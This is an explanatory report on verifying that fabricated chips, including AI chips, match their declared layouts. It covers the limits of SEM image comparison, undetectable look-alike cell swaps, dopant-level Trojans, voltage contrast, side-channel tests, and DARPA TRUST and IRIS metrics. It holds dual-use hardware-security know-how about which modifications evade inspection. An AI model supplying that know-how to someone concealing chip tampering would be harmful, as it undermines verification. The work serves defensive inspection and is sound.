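Dorschel and colleagues also ran their method on the 24 replaced cells from the original trial and found all of them, including the three the blue team had missed. The table compares the false positives.

| Node | Replaced cells found, original method | Replaced cells found, via positions | False positives, original method | False positives, via positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
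| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The paper's text reports fewer false positives with the new method on three of the four chips, but its figures show fewer on only two and slightly more at 40 nm. At 65 nm, the new method flagged about 1% of all cells. A reviewer spending ten seconds on each picture would need about 14 hours to check them, so template matching is the better choice for the 65 nm images.

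The 28 nm result is the most useful one for an inspector. On the same noisy images, the new method found twice as many replaced cells with about a quarter of the false alarms. It had an advantage over the blue team because the answers were no longer secret. Moos, who had edited the files, worked on both studies, and the original paper includes pictures of the changed cells. A test on a new set of hidden changes would measure the method's performance more reliably.

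### What better images can do

The three missed cells were visible, but the older software couldn't distinguish them from noise. Cleaner samples and sharper images would make such cells easier to detect, and would probably remove most of the false alarms at 65 nm.

Dorschel and colleagues point out that no method based on vias could separate two cells whose vias are in the same places, even with perfect preparation and no noise. Such cells do different jobs, so they must differ somewhere other than in the vias. Template matching, which also uses the trench isolation, did little better on these pairs. Some pairs show slight differences in structure, but the team isn't sure that an inspector could use these to identify individual cells. The two tie cells at 40 nm look identical.

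An inspector could also expose the lowest metal layer from the front, which might distinguish some similar cells, such as an inverter and a NOR gate in the 40 nm library. It would do little to distinguish the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nm, because their contacts are in identical places and the metal above them is the same or nearly so. Preparing this layer is also more expensive, and the software would have to compare outlines instead of points. Microscopy that shows doping could distinguish some of the remaining pairs, but the team expects imaging a whole die this way to be extremely costly.

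Dorschel and colleagues limit their claim to the images in the dataset and the features their software uses. Another kind of imaging may separate cells that look the same in these images. But an inspector who relies on backside images can't rule out that some inverters are really buffers, even if the match is perfect.

### Barring look-alike cells

A designer can avoid the problem by not using those cells. The five identical pairs at 28 nm involve nine types of cell, each with eight variants. Dorschel and colleagues put all 72 on the list of cells the design software may not use, then had the software produce the layout again. The new layout took up 0.013% more area, timing worsened by 0.047%, and power use rose by 0.022%. On a chip of one square millimetre, the extra area would be 130 square microns, enough for about 200 average cells at that node.

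The designer has to bar both cells in a pair. If only XNOR gates were barred, a cheat could replace one of the design's XOR gates with an XNOR. With both barred, the cheat can still take an XNOR from the library but has to put it in place of a cell that looks different, where the comparison has a good chance of detecting it.

The overhead is low enough that there seems little reason not to do this for a security circuit. It may be higher for an AI chip. The team measured it on a small processor core designed to run at 50 MHz, which is slow enough to leave the software plenty of freedom to choose other gates. A fast chip has less slack, and the adders in its matrix-multiplication units normally use many XOR gates. A stricter list that also barred the pairs scoring 0.99 would add more overhead, but the team did not measure how much.

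To learn which cells to bar, designers have to examine each library only once, either on a finished chip or in the library's drawings. Dorschel and colleagues would like cell library makers to go further and adopt a minimum visual difference between cells as a design rule. At least, no two types should share a via pattern.

If an agreement barred certain cells, inspectors could check compliance on paper, just by looking up which cell types occur in the declared layout. The rule would have to apply before the design was finished, so it wouldn't help with chips already in production.

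It also depends on Dorschel and colleagues' assumption that the cheat replaces a cell with another from the same library, as a single employee with access to the files might. They exclude a fully malicious fab because they see no practical defence against one. A fab acting on its government's orders could draw a new cell that resembles the one it replaces, and barring existing cells would not prevent that.

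### How far the results reach

The trial tested few changes, so its perfect scores are weak evidence that the method catches every change. A method that caught only 60% of random replacements would still find six out of six about one time in twenty. Pooling the three older chips gives 18 out of 18, which a method with an 85% detection rate would also achieve about one time in twenty. At 28 nm, the result of three out of six is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from about one in eight to seven in eight.

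An inspector would probably catch a larger change. Suppose the original method catches half of all random replacements at 28 nm, and that each catch is independent. The chance of missing all of ten replaced cells is then about one in a thousand. An extra block of matrix-multiplication units would contain thousands of cells that the file lacks, and the comparison found every added cell in the trial. The calculation doesn't apply to someone who uses only look-alike cells, because each further swap is as hard to see as the first.

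Each node is also represented by only one library, so the poor result at 28 nm could be typical of that node or peculiar to one supplier. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* labels the cells anonymously and omits their internal layouts, so outsiders can't identify who made the libraries.

Evidence from other libraries suggests that identical cells are common but avoidable. Dorschel and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who compared SEM images with design files at 55 nm and took their reference cells directly from the layout. Liu and colleagues found no two cells with indistinguishable via patterns, but warned that many look similar. Wilson and colleagues made similar remarks about a 32 nm and a 90 nm library. The 55 nm result and the 65 nm library in the dataset show that a working library doesn't need identical cells.

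Neither analysis of the dataset checked the wiring, so neither could have caught a cut or rerouted wire. Leaving out the wiring also made added gates harder to find than in a real inspection, because a gate needs wires to have any effect, and those wires would show in the metal layers. The design files cover only the area with standard cells, so the trial has no results for memory blocks.

### Tests on newer chips

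The smallest node in the dataset is 28 nm, which fabs introduced around 2010. Karadağ and colleagues surveyed research on recovering circuits from chips and found the same gap. Of the 40 papers that named a node, most dealt with chips between 180 nm and 28 nm. Four covered FinFETs, transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel, which the industry adopted around 2012. None covered the gate-all-around transistors that followed about ten years later. The survey leaves out papers that deal only with Trojans, so it could have missed a test like the Bochum one on a newer chip.

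More recent work has focused on better software. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) trained a neural network to turn noisy SEM images into clean drawings of the cells. They used a microprocessor from an internet-connected device and removed the layers above the transistors with acid. By comparing the network's drawings with the original layout, they detected altered shapes with more than 91% accuracy.

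This is far from the accuracy needed to find one changed cell in a million. If the remaining 9% were mistakes about ordinary shapes, a region with a million shapes would give 90,000 false results. The images also covered less than 0.2% of the die, an area 156 microns across. But Maitra and colleagues show that software can handle debris and uneven etching, which caused many of the false alarms in the Bochum trial.

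Tests are scarce partly because laboratories seldom publish chip images, which reveal valuable designs. Karadağ and colleagues surveyed 187 papers, which came with 30 sets of software, images and other material, and could reproduce the main results from only seven of those sets. They suggest photographing open-source chips made with openly published manufacturing rules, because researchers could legally share the images.

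Artificial images may also help. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation*, a program trained on 505 small images of a smart card chip generated 5,000 new ones. Software trained only on the artificial images traced the shapes in real ones better than software trained on 350 real images. The experiment did not test whether the software could find an altered cell.

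An inspectorate could fill part of the gap with the method Moos used. Anyone who holds a modern chip's layout can change a few cells in a copy of the file and ask analysts to find the differences from an unaltered die, so no fab has to make a special chip. The inspectorate could include look-alike cells as well as random ones in the changes, and repeat the test for each new product. It would then know how many changes its own analysts miss on the chips it inspects.

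## Can imaging reveal changes that leave the drawn shapes intact?

The comparisons described so far check outlines and positions. Two dies can match in both and still behave differently, because a chip's behaviour also depends on the chemistry of its silicon, how the fab processed it and the data in its memories. An inspector can see some of these differences under an electron or ion beam, but must prepare the die differently.

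### What an ordinary image leaves out

Fabs dope silicon to make it n-type, in which electrons carry the current, or p-type, in which gaps left by missing electrons do. The type determines whether a transistor turns on at a high or a low voltage, and the wrong type can stop it from switching at all. Dopant atoms are so sparse that both types look much the same in an ordinary image. Layers in the layout file show which areas should receive which dopant, but an inspector can't check these layers against an image that shows only outlines. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed in 2013, and again in the extended *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014), that changes to the doping would escape optical inspection.

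Process settings are also hard to see. In each transistor, an insulating film separates the silicon from the gate, the electrode that turns the transistor on and off. If the film is too thin or made of the wrong material, the transistor leaks current. Fabs had thinned this film to about a nanometre more than 20 years ago, while an SEM typically resolves details of 1 to 20 nanometres, according to Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, a study of a type of permanent memory.

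Whether an image shows stored data depends on the type of memory. The contents of a mask ROM are part of the drawn shapes, and a blown metal fuse has a visible gap. In an antifuse, a high voltage instead creates a connection by punching through a thin insulating film. Zonenberg and colleagues explain that in modern antifuses this damage is too small to see in an ordinary SEM image. A transmission electron microscope can show it, but one laboratory quoted them slightly over $3,000 to cut out and image a single specimen.

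Chip makers often sell one die as several products, using stored data to disable different parts in each, so the dies may look identical. An inspector who wants to know what a die could do should therefore count every block on it, including any that the maker says are switched off.

Altered doping, like other very small changes, is mainly a concern for security circuits such as a guarantee processor, because disabling a single transistor could weaken them.

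### How passive voltage contrast works

Passive voltage contrast makes electrical differences visible. Nearly all laboratories that trace chip failures use it, as Rosenkranz (2011) reports in *Failure localization with active and passive voltage contrast in FIB and SEM*.

To check doping, the laboratory first removes the metal wiring to expose the contacts, so that each contact connects only to the transistor and the silicon below it. As the microscope's beam scans the surface, it knocks out low-energy electrons, called secondary electrons. A detector counts them, and the count sets the brightness of each point in the image.

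At suitable beam energies, more electrons leave a contact's surface than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged. The charge pulls some of the secondary electrons back before they reach the detector, and the contact looks dark. But if the contact has a good path to a large body of silicon, electrons flow in to replace those lost, so the contact stays close to neutral and looks bright.

Doping affects this path because a boundary between n-type and p-type silicon acts as a diode, which lets current through in only one direction. Each transistor sits in a well, a larger area of doped silicon, and the wells sit in the silicon of the die, which is usually p-type. There are four possible combinations under a contact:

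- A p-type region in a p-type well has no diode in the way, so it can draw electrons from the whole die.
- An n-type region in an n-type well can draw on the well, but the diode beneath the well blocks the rest of the die.
- A p-type region in an n-type well can also draw on the well, but only across a diode, which leaves the contact at a slightly higher voltage.
- An n-type region in a p-type well is cut off by a diode and has only its own small supply.

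The contacts should therefore get darker from the top of this list to the bottom.

Doping also affects brightness more directly. *Resolving the Electron Plume within a Scanning Electron Microscope* (2025) shows a square of p-type silicon that looks brighter than the n-type silicon around it, because the electric fields at the two surfaces differ.

The same principle works with a beam of positive ions. Zonenberg and colleagues used a focused ion beam to read antifuses on a 40 nm microcontroller, after about a day of preparation and a few hours of imaging. The simple version of their method showed two neighbouring rows of memory combined, so it could not always recover individual bits. An ion beam also wears away the surface as it scans.

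### The test on a real chip

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, tested whether doping is invisible. They used a 180 nm chip with an array of small programmable cells, in which doping alone determines what each cell computes. Three of the researchers had earlier proposed this kind of cell to make chips harder to copy. The array had ten cells for each of ten settings. To read a setting, the researchers had to tell apart the four combinations of region and well.

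The chip was polished down to the contacts and photographed with three instruments. The cells were hardly distinguishable under an optical microscope at 100 times magnification, but the contacts clearly differed in brightness under a scanning electron microscope (SEM). The focused ion beam also showed differences. *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits*, the journal version of the study, describes the ion beam results as partial but sufficient. Only the SEM separated all four combinations, and it needed high magnification to do so.

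| Silicon under the contact | SEM at 1,500 times | SEM at 6,000 to 30,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| p-type region in a p-type well | Black | White |
| n-type region in an n-type well | Black | Light grey |
| p-type region in an n-type well | White | Dark grey |
| n-type region in a p-type well | Black | Black |

The right-hand column has the order expected from positive charging. The left-hand column does not, but it would fit a surface that charged negatively. The diodes would then block in the opposite direction, and only a p-type region in an n-type well would hold its charge. Negative charge repels secondary electrons towards the detector, so its contact would look bright. Whatever the cause, the same contact can be black at one setting and white at another, so an inspector has to calibrate the microscope on contacts with known doping before drawing conclusions from brightness.

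The experiment refutes the general claim that imaging cannot reveal doping. *CRESS* (2026), a study of attacks that rely on reverse engineering, still names passive voltage contrast as the countermeasure. But Sugawara and colleagues worked with an old process and a chip designed for the purpose. They also knew where to look, so they did not have to find one wrong contact among millions.

### Checking the doping of a whole die

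Checking the doping requires imaging the contact layer as well as the metal layers. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that the contact layer takes at most 16 times as many images as a metal layer, because telling all four combinations apart requires four times the magnification in each direction. In their example, an encryption circuit equivalent to about 15,000 gates would take about 77 images at 1,500 times magnification. At 6,000 times, it would take more than 1,200 images, each showing about a dozen gates.

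These numbers are large but not prohibitive. At the higher magnification, the region that Puschner and colleagues searched on their 65 nm chip would take about 6,000 images, not counting overlaps, compared with the 4,225 that make up their picture of that chip. Newer chips would need more images for the same area because their contacts are smaller and closer together.

Keeping the contrast the same everywhere may be harder, and Dorschel and colleagues also expect uniform quality across an entire die to be hard to achieve. Zonenberg and colleagues note that the scan rate, the beam voltage and any coating on the sample all affect the result. Rosenkranz and Werner, in *Comparison of Active and Passive Voltage Contrast for Failure Localization*, also describe cases in which passive contrast failed because current leaked away and the structures that should have looked dark never charged up.

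Uneven polishing would also change the image. If the polishing stops too early in one area, leftover metal may still connect several contacts, which will then share charge. If it goes too deep, it removes the contacts. Removing material evenly is difficult, as measurements from the other side of the die show. Dizon-Paradis, Varshney and colleagues (2023), in *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance*, mapped an Intel processor after thinning it from the back and found that the remaining silicon varied from 3 to 6.5 microns in thickness.

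To check the doping with passive voltage contrast, the inspector would need a different die from the one used for backside imaging, because backside imaging removes the silicon under the transistors and passive voltage contrast needs that silicon to supply charge. If the laboratory is already stripping another die from the front to image the wiring, it could check the doping on that die when it reaches the contacts.

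A declared layout would help here too, provided it includes the doping layers. In *Fault Identification by Use of a Simulated Passive Voltage Contrast Reference*, Fredrickson used standard design-checking software to calculate from the design which features should look bright or dark. An analyst can then compare the result with the SEM image. Fredrickson was looking for faulty connections, but an inspector could try the same approach for doping. An inspector could also compare copies of the same cell, as in the backside tests, and look for contacts with the wrong brightness.

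Fabs already use voltage contrast over large areas. *Full-Wafer Voltage Contrast Inspection for Detection of BEOL Defects* (Hahn, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to inspect an entire wafer for defects in the wiring. But a fab can inspect a wafer partway through production, while the layer of interest is still exposed. Someone who receives a finished die has to expose that layer first. For now, checking the doping of a small security block seems more realistic than checking that of a whole AI chip.

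### FinFETs and nanosheets

Nobody appears to have published a test of passive voltage contrast for checking the doping of FinFETs or of nanosheet transistors, the main type of gate-all-around transistor. The available evidence comes from people looking for manufacturing faults, who usually know roughly where the fault is.

Voltage contrast is still useful for finding faults in FinFET and gate-all-around devices. *Applications of PVC and Progressive FIB Milling in Identifying Top-down Invisible Defect* (2022) describes three cases in which passive voltage contrast helped analysts trace faults in FinFET memory. *SEM-based Nanoprobing and Active Voltage Contrast in Advanced GAA Device FA* (2026) reports three successful investigations of gate-all-around circuits at the 2 nm node. These used active voltage contrast, in which the operator applies an external voltage, and tiny probes that touch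 individual contacts. This approach is practical for a few suspect transistors but not for millions.

The contrast may also reveal some process settings. Researchers at the Belgian institute imec, in a paper in *Metrology, Inspection, and Process Control XL, Pt 1*, measured how test structures charged under an electron beam. The signal responded to leakage caused by either the thickness of a film or the choice of material. On gate-all-around transistors, they could estimate the leakage to within about a factor of ten, which could reveal a badly leaking gate but not a subtle change. They took these measurements on pads connected to the gates, and ordinary circuits don't have such pads.

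Dawood, Chen and colleagues, however, describe two failures in 20 nm logic chips where passive voltage contrast showed nothing unusual and only probing revealed the cause. In some chips, an insulating layer between the transistors and the silicon below cuts off the supply of charge. Teague Sheridan and Nedeau (2020), in *Combined SCM and Nanoprobing Study of Resistive Fails on SOI FinFET Devices*, call the passive method "more complex" on such chips. For their 14 nm FinFETs, they used scanning capacitance microscopy, which moves a fine tip across the surface and measures how the silicon beneath responds to a voltage.

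Scanning a chip with a tip is slow because each scan covers so little of it. *Die-Level Scanning Capacitance Microscopy Fault Isolation on SOI Fin-FET Devices* gives the scanned area as several microns. If each scan covered a square five microns across, a square millimetre would need 40,000 scans. Gate-all-around transistors are harder still, because existing tip-based methods often lack the resolution or sensitivity for such small three-dimensional structures, according to *On the Contrast Mechanism of Scanning Microwave Impedance Microscopy*. The microwave method in that paper distinguished n-type from p-type silicon in flat test stripes two microns wide, more than twice the width of an average cell on the 28 nm chip in the Bochum trial.

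### What electrical tests add

An inspector can also switch the chip on and run a functional test, which feeds in signals and checks the outputs. This can expose a fault that no image shows. In the design of a small processor, Dorschel and colleagues swapped two or three look-alike cells so that the check on access to protected memory always passed. Backside images could not reveal the change, but any program that tried to read protected memory without permission would have exposed it. They add that an attacker could make the change harder to notice by having it wait for a trigger.

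Many chips have a built-in self-test that generates test signals and condenses the responses into a short code. A faulty response sometimes produces the same code as a correct one. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) warns that doping changes can pass such a test. Tamper-detection circuits don't fully solve the problem, because a dishonest fab could alter them too.

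Side-channel measurements record physical effects of a running chip, such as its power use or the magnetic field around it. An extra circuit may change these slightly even if all the outputs are correct. Small changes are hard to recognise, and existing electromagnetic methods often need a trusted chip or labelled examples for comparison. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) try to do without either by testing statistically whether a chip's emissions fall into distinct groups, which could mean that a hidden circuit is active some of the time. A doping change that is always present might produce only one group, which would leave the method nothing to separate.

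A hidden circuit that stays idle is harder to detect. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) transmit a radio signal at the chip and analyse the reflection. Switching inside the chip changes its electrical impedance, which alters the reflected signal. They aim to detect the small impedance differences that an added circuit causes, even if nobody has triggered it.

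None of these methods can replace imaging, because a normal result may only mean that the change was too small to measure or that the test never triggered it. But electrical tests leave the chip intact, so an inspector could measure hundreds of chips and dissect only a few, including any with unusual readings. This would make it harder for a fab to hide a few altered chips among unaltered ones, though it would not help if every chip had the same change. The laboratory has to run the tests before it opens a chip, because a stripped die no longer works.

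## What did US defence programmes ask of the comparison?

In the mid-2000s, advanced chipmaking was moving abroad, and the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether chips from fabs outside its control matched their designs. An inspector under an AI agreement would face much the same problem. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, warned in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005) that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could reliably detect a compromised chip. In an appendix, Randy Goodall of the industry consortium SEMATECH doubted that non-destructive tests could verify foreign-made chips, and suggested comparing the cost of checking with that of building or upgrading a small fab.

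The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's research arm, responded with the TRUST in Integrated Circuits programme, which tried to make the check reliable and to measure how reliable it was. Collins (2007), in *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort*, assumed that the adversary was a state with a modern chip industry and plenty of time, talent and staff. The programme's metrics team took it for granted that such an adversary could alter a chip, and asked whether anyone would notice the change.

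### Counting every change

DARPA gave the attack, the test chips and the scoring to separate teams. According to Collins's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute produced the test chips and software, and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University handled the metrics. Raytheon, BAE Systems and other contractors had to find the changes. They all worked on the same test articles, so DARPA could compare their scores. The separation was incomplete because the Information Sciences Institute also belonged to a group developing X-ray analysis for the programme.

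Earlier work looked for Trojans, but *TRUST*, the web page for DARPA's programme, describes a rule that counts any change to the chip as the signal to detect. This makes scoring easier, because people may disagree about whether a circuit is malicious, but the red team knows exactly which transistors it altered. The rule also suits an inspector, who can report that a die differs from its file without working out why. But harmless changes count too, so the software has to recognise the fab's routine additions, such as metal fill.

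Inspectors have to check each design afresh, even if the fab has a good record. *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* points out that an adversary may leave a design alone when the risk of exposure outweighs the benefit. A fab could therefore deliver unaltered chips for years and alter only a design that is worth the risk.

TRUST covered changes that enter a custom chip during design, changes that an untrusted fab makes, and changes to FPGAs (chips whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture). An inspector with a declared layout faces the fab problem, which Collins expected to involve features of 90 nm and below and nine or more layers. The contractors also had to do all their delayering on a single chip, a severe restriction because Karadağ and colleagues found that perfect results require several samples.

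### The targets

DARPA set go/no-go targets for each phase. In Phase I of the fab task, a contractor had to detect each altered transistor with a probability of 90% and raise false alarms on no more than one in a thousand unaltered ones. The test chip had to contain 100,000 transistors, and the contractor had 480 hours of combined human and machine time. The FPGA targets were the same, but the custom-design task required only 80% detection. The metrics counted altered connections as well as altered transistors.

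Collins shows why both rates matter, using a chip with a million transistors, two of them rogue. One test checks each transistor individually, finding one of the two rogue transistors and wrongly flagging four good ones, so its detection rate is 50% and its false-alarm rate is four in a million. The other test checks functions and shows that an adder made of 2,048 transistors gives wrong answers. Both rogue transistors are in the adder, so the detection rate is 100%. But the test also flags 2,046 good transistors, about two in a thousand, which is twice the Phase I limit. The second test would still be useful to an inspector who only needs to know that something is wrong.

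*Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program* (Tatum, 2015), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, lists numbers for all three phases.

| Target | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of altered transistors | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| False alarms among unaltered transistors | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
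| Transistors on the chip | 100,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
| Time allowed | 480 hours | 240 hours | 120 hours |

Tatum introduces these figures as results of a test on an adder, but the Phase I column matches DARPA's targets for the custom-design task, so they are evidently goals. The fab targets for the later phases may have differed. By Phase III, a contractor would have had to check 500 times as many transistors in a quarter of the time, or 2,000 times as many per hour.

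### How many changes does a test need?

A contractor who finds nine out of ten altered transistors has not shown that the method detects 90% of them, because a worse method could do as well by luck. The metrics team therefore required 90% confidence that the true rate met the target. Suppose the red team alters M transistors and the contractor finds m of them. The lower bound on the detection rate, at confidence C, is

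BETAINV(1 − C, m + 1, M − m + 1)

If the chip has N transistors and the contractor raises n false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is

BETAINV(C, n/r + 1, (N − n)/r + 1)

Here r is the resolution, the number of transistors in the smallest group the method can flag. BETAINV is a spreadsheet function that returns a quantile of the beta distribution. This distribution shows how plausible each rate is after the test, assuming all rates from 0 to 100% were equally plausible before it.

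If the contractor finds all M altered transistors, the probability that the true detection rate is below 90% simplifies to 0.9^(M + 1). This is 10.9% for 20 transistors, which is slightly too high, and 9.8% for 21, so finding all 21 is just enough to meet the target.

The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If a method with a resolution of one transistor raises no false alarms on N clean transistors, the probability that its true false-alarm rate exceeds one in a thousand is 0.999^(N + 1). The metrics team gives 2,302 as the smallest number of transistors that brings this probability below 10%.

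In a larger test, with 1,000 altered transistors, a contractor could miss 87 and still pass. On a chip of 100,000 transistors, the metrics team allows up to 87 false alarms. A total of 100 would be a rate of exactly one in a thousand, which leaves no margin for chance.

Resolution matters because a method that flags larger groups of transistors gets fewer trials per chip in which to test for false alarms. On a chip of 100,000 transistors, a method that raises no false alarms can prove the Phase I rate only if its groups contain 43 transistors or fewer. A method that gives one result for the whole die, such as a measurement of its total power use, gets only one trial per die, so by the same formula it would have to test about 2,302 unaltered dies without a false alarm.

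The bounds assume that detections are independent, a condition Collins listed among the programme's technical challenges. The assumption is doubtful for an image comparison. If the red team replaces six NAND gates, it alters 24 transistors, but the contractor will probably find or miss the four in each gate together. A perfect score would pass if it counted as 24 successes, but if it counted as six, it would support a detection rate of only about 72%.

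By comparison, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of 40 changes, or 92.5%, in the Bochum trial, which counted cells. The TRUST formula gives a lower bound of about 84% for that result, so the trial would not have proved a 90% detection rate. They had about one false alarm for every 6,600 cells, which was well within the Phase I limit but above the Phase II limit. Their task was easier in one respect, because they did not have to check the wiring.

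The formulas also can't correct for an unrepresentative test, such as one that uses only random swaps and no look-alike cells.

### The false-alarm target on a large die

A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand was manageable on the Phase I chip, where it meant about 100 alarms. On a die with 100 billion transistors, it would mean 100 million. A reviewer spending ten seconds on each would need about 140 working years. Many alarms would fall on neighbouring transistors, which a reviewer could check together, but there would still be far too many to review.

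Even the Phase III target of one in a million would leave 100,000 false alarms on such a die, which would take one person about 280 hours, or seven weeks, to review. That is tolerable for an important inspection, but a single altered gate would account for only a handful of the alarms, and a tired reviewer could easily dismiss them.

Checking a second die could reduce the number of false alarms, because its dust and noise should fall in different places. If each comparison has a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, and the inspector keeps only alarms that occur at the same place on both dies, the combined rate is one in a million, the same as the Phase III target. But a real change must also trigger both comparisons, so a detection rate of 90% on each die falls to 81% for the pair. And if the software misreads a certain shape every time, the false alarm will recur on the second die.

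### What TRUST achieved

No measured detection or false-alarm rate from any phase of TRUST appears to be public. Such measurements probably exist, since the Information Sciences Institute lists a DARPA project in which its "black hat" team built benchmark hardware Trojans and analysed the defenders' capabilities. Without the results, TRUST shows what DARPA considered worth attempting but not whether anyone can do it.

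The programme produced software, which the Air Force Research Laboratory made available for Tatum's research. According to Tatum, the tools worked at gate level. To look for changes that a gate-level check would miss, Tatum drew small circuits in commercial design software, extracted one netlist from the circuit diagram and another from the layout, and compared the two. In one experiment, Tatum joined two inverters with a metal line and varied the line's length and width.

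Tatum concluded that the TRUST tools did not effectively check for errors in such lines and missed parasitic capacitance, which is unwanted electrical storage between nearby pieces of metal. Both can delay a signal enough to make a chip fail. A netlist comparison misses them because a netlist records only which points each wire joins. An inspector using one would also have to compare the wires' shapes. Tatum's experiments were design exercises on circuits of a few gates and did not involve a fabricated chip, so they do not show how often this weakness matters.

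### IRIS and chips without a trusted design

TRUST required a trusted version of the design from some stage, so that everything later could be compared with it. DARPA's next programme, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), dealt with the many chips the military buys without having their designs. Defense Industry Daily dates the IRIS call for proposals to September 2010 and reports a $6.6 million contract for the Information Sciences Institute to supply test articles.

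According to DARPA's *IRIS*, the programme, now complete, aimed to work out what a chip does without destroying it, given only limited specifications. Contractors would have to image the transistors, recognise the devices and determine how they connect. DARPA also wanted to estimate a chip's reliability from a few samples.

One result was a microscope that scans a chip with a very narrow infrared laser beam. DARPA (2014) announced that a Navy laboratory, the Crane division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center, had received one for forensic work, including on chips that law enforcement had confiscated. According to DARPA, the microscope reveals both a chip's construction and the function of its circuits at the transistor level. DARPA gives no error rates, so it's unclear how the images compare with those from an electron microscope.

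### Finding counters and adders in a bare netlist

IRIS also paid for research on interpreting recovered netlists. A bare netlist does not show which gates belong together, so an analyst might have 14,000 gates and no indication that 200 of them form an adder. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues developed software that recovers such blocks automatically, which they describe in *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis*.

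The software first looks for the small repeated circuits that make up larger blocks. For each gate, it lists the sets of up to six signals that fully determine the gate's output, usually between 15 and 35 sets. It then works out how the output depends on each set and compares the result with a library of known functions. An adder, for example, needs a circuit that carries a 1 to the next column when at least two of its three inputs are 1. In Boolean notation, this is

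carry = ab + bc + ca

The software compares what the gates compute, not how they are arranged, so it recognises a carry circuit whether or not the designer built it from NAND gates.

Next, it looks at how the circuits it has found are connected. If each circuit in a chain feeds its carry output to the next, the chain is probably an adder. If many circuits each choose between two inputs and share a control signal, they probably form a multiplexer, which selects one of two multi-bit numbers.

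These blocks also show which wires carry the bits of one number. The software follows each group of wires through neighbouring gates to find more groups. On the largest test design, it started with 758 groups and found 2,461 more. The software then extracts the logic between groups and compares it with a library of larger components.

Blocks with memory need a different approach. A counter consists of latches, circuits that each store one bit. When a counter goes from 0111 to 1000, its top bit changes because all the bits below it are 1. The software therefore looks for groups of latches where each latch receives signals from all the lower ones. It then uses a solver to check that each bit flips exactly when the lower bits are all 1, or all 0 if the counter counts down. All the bits must also start and reset under the same conditions. The software checks shift registers, which pass bits along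 a line of latches, in a similar way.

To find a register file, a small memory inside a processor, the software looks for trees of gates that start at latches and lead to a single output. It checks that every address selects exactly one latch, and that the circuit can write to every latch but never to latches in two different words at once.

Subramanyan and colleagues tested the software on eight designs. The table shows the share of gates that it assigned to a recognised block.

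| Design | Gates | Gates assigned to a block | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip router | 944 | 53% | 4 seconds |
| Voting machine controller | 1,291 | 51% | 10 seconds |
| Open8 processor | 1,807 | 66% | 33 seconds |
| 8080 processor | 2,258 | 59% | 60 seconds |
| PIC microcontroller | 3,466 | 70% | 25 seconds |
| 16-bit MIPS processor | 6,986 | 93% | 31 seconds |
| 8051 microcontroller | 8,093 | 70% | 242 seconds |
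| 32-bit RISC processor | 14,291 | 85% | 529 seconds |

Overall, it placed 78% of the 39,136 gates in under 16 minutes. It did best on designs that repeat the same circuit for every bit of a number, and worst on those with a lot of irregular control logic. In a longer study, *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2014) covered 68% of the gates in a design with more than 375,000 logic elements. They also report that the software helped an analyst find hardware Trojans in a bare netlist.

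These percentages measure the share of gates the software can identify, which is only part of understanding the chip. An analyst who knows that a block is a counter still has to find out what it counts. In the largest design, roughly 120,000 elements remained unexplained, and a backdoor may need only a few gates. Someone hiding one would probably put it in the control logic, where the software performs worst.

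### When the declared layout is in doubt

Even a method that scored perfectly on the TRUST fab task would not reveal anything the maker had hidden in the declared layout itself. To look for that, the inspector has to work out what the declared circuit does, and the IRIS research is useful for this.

Collins called a related problem in the design task the "if-and-only-if" problem and thought it might be the hardest in the programme. Commercial design tools check that a circuit does everything in its specification, but they generally don't check that it does nothing else. Collins suggested running a design through tools from different vendors and looking for significant differences between the results. This could reveal something a dishonest tool had added, but not something the designer had added in the original description.

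Subramanyan and colleagues' methods don't need an original description, but they suit a declared layout better than a chip of unknown design. According to Karadağ and colleagues, almost all netlist analysis methods assume a netlist without errors, which is unrealistic when it comes from images of a die. Subramanyan and colleagues generated their netlists with design software, so their tests did not include such errors. An inspector who has the full layout file can extract a clean netlist from it to analyse, and use the images only to confirm that the die matches the layout. If the maker withholds the layout, the inspector has to analyse a netlist full of imaging errors, as in IRIS.

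The methods are probably most useful for identifying what kind of product the layout describes. Matrix-multiplication units consist of many repeated multipliers and adders, a regular structure that the software recognises best. Counting them would help an inspector judge whether a chip declared as a smartphone processor is actually an AI chip, or whether the maker has understated a chip's performance. To rule out a backdoor, the inspector would also have to explain the irregular parts of the layout.

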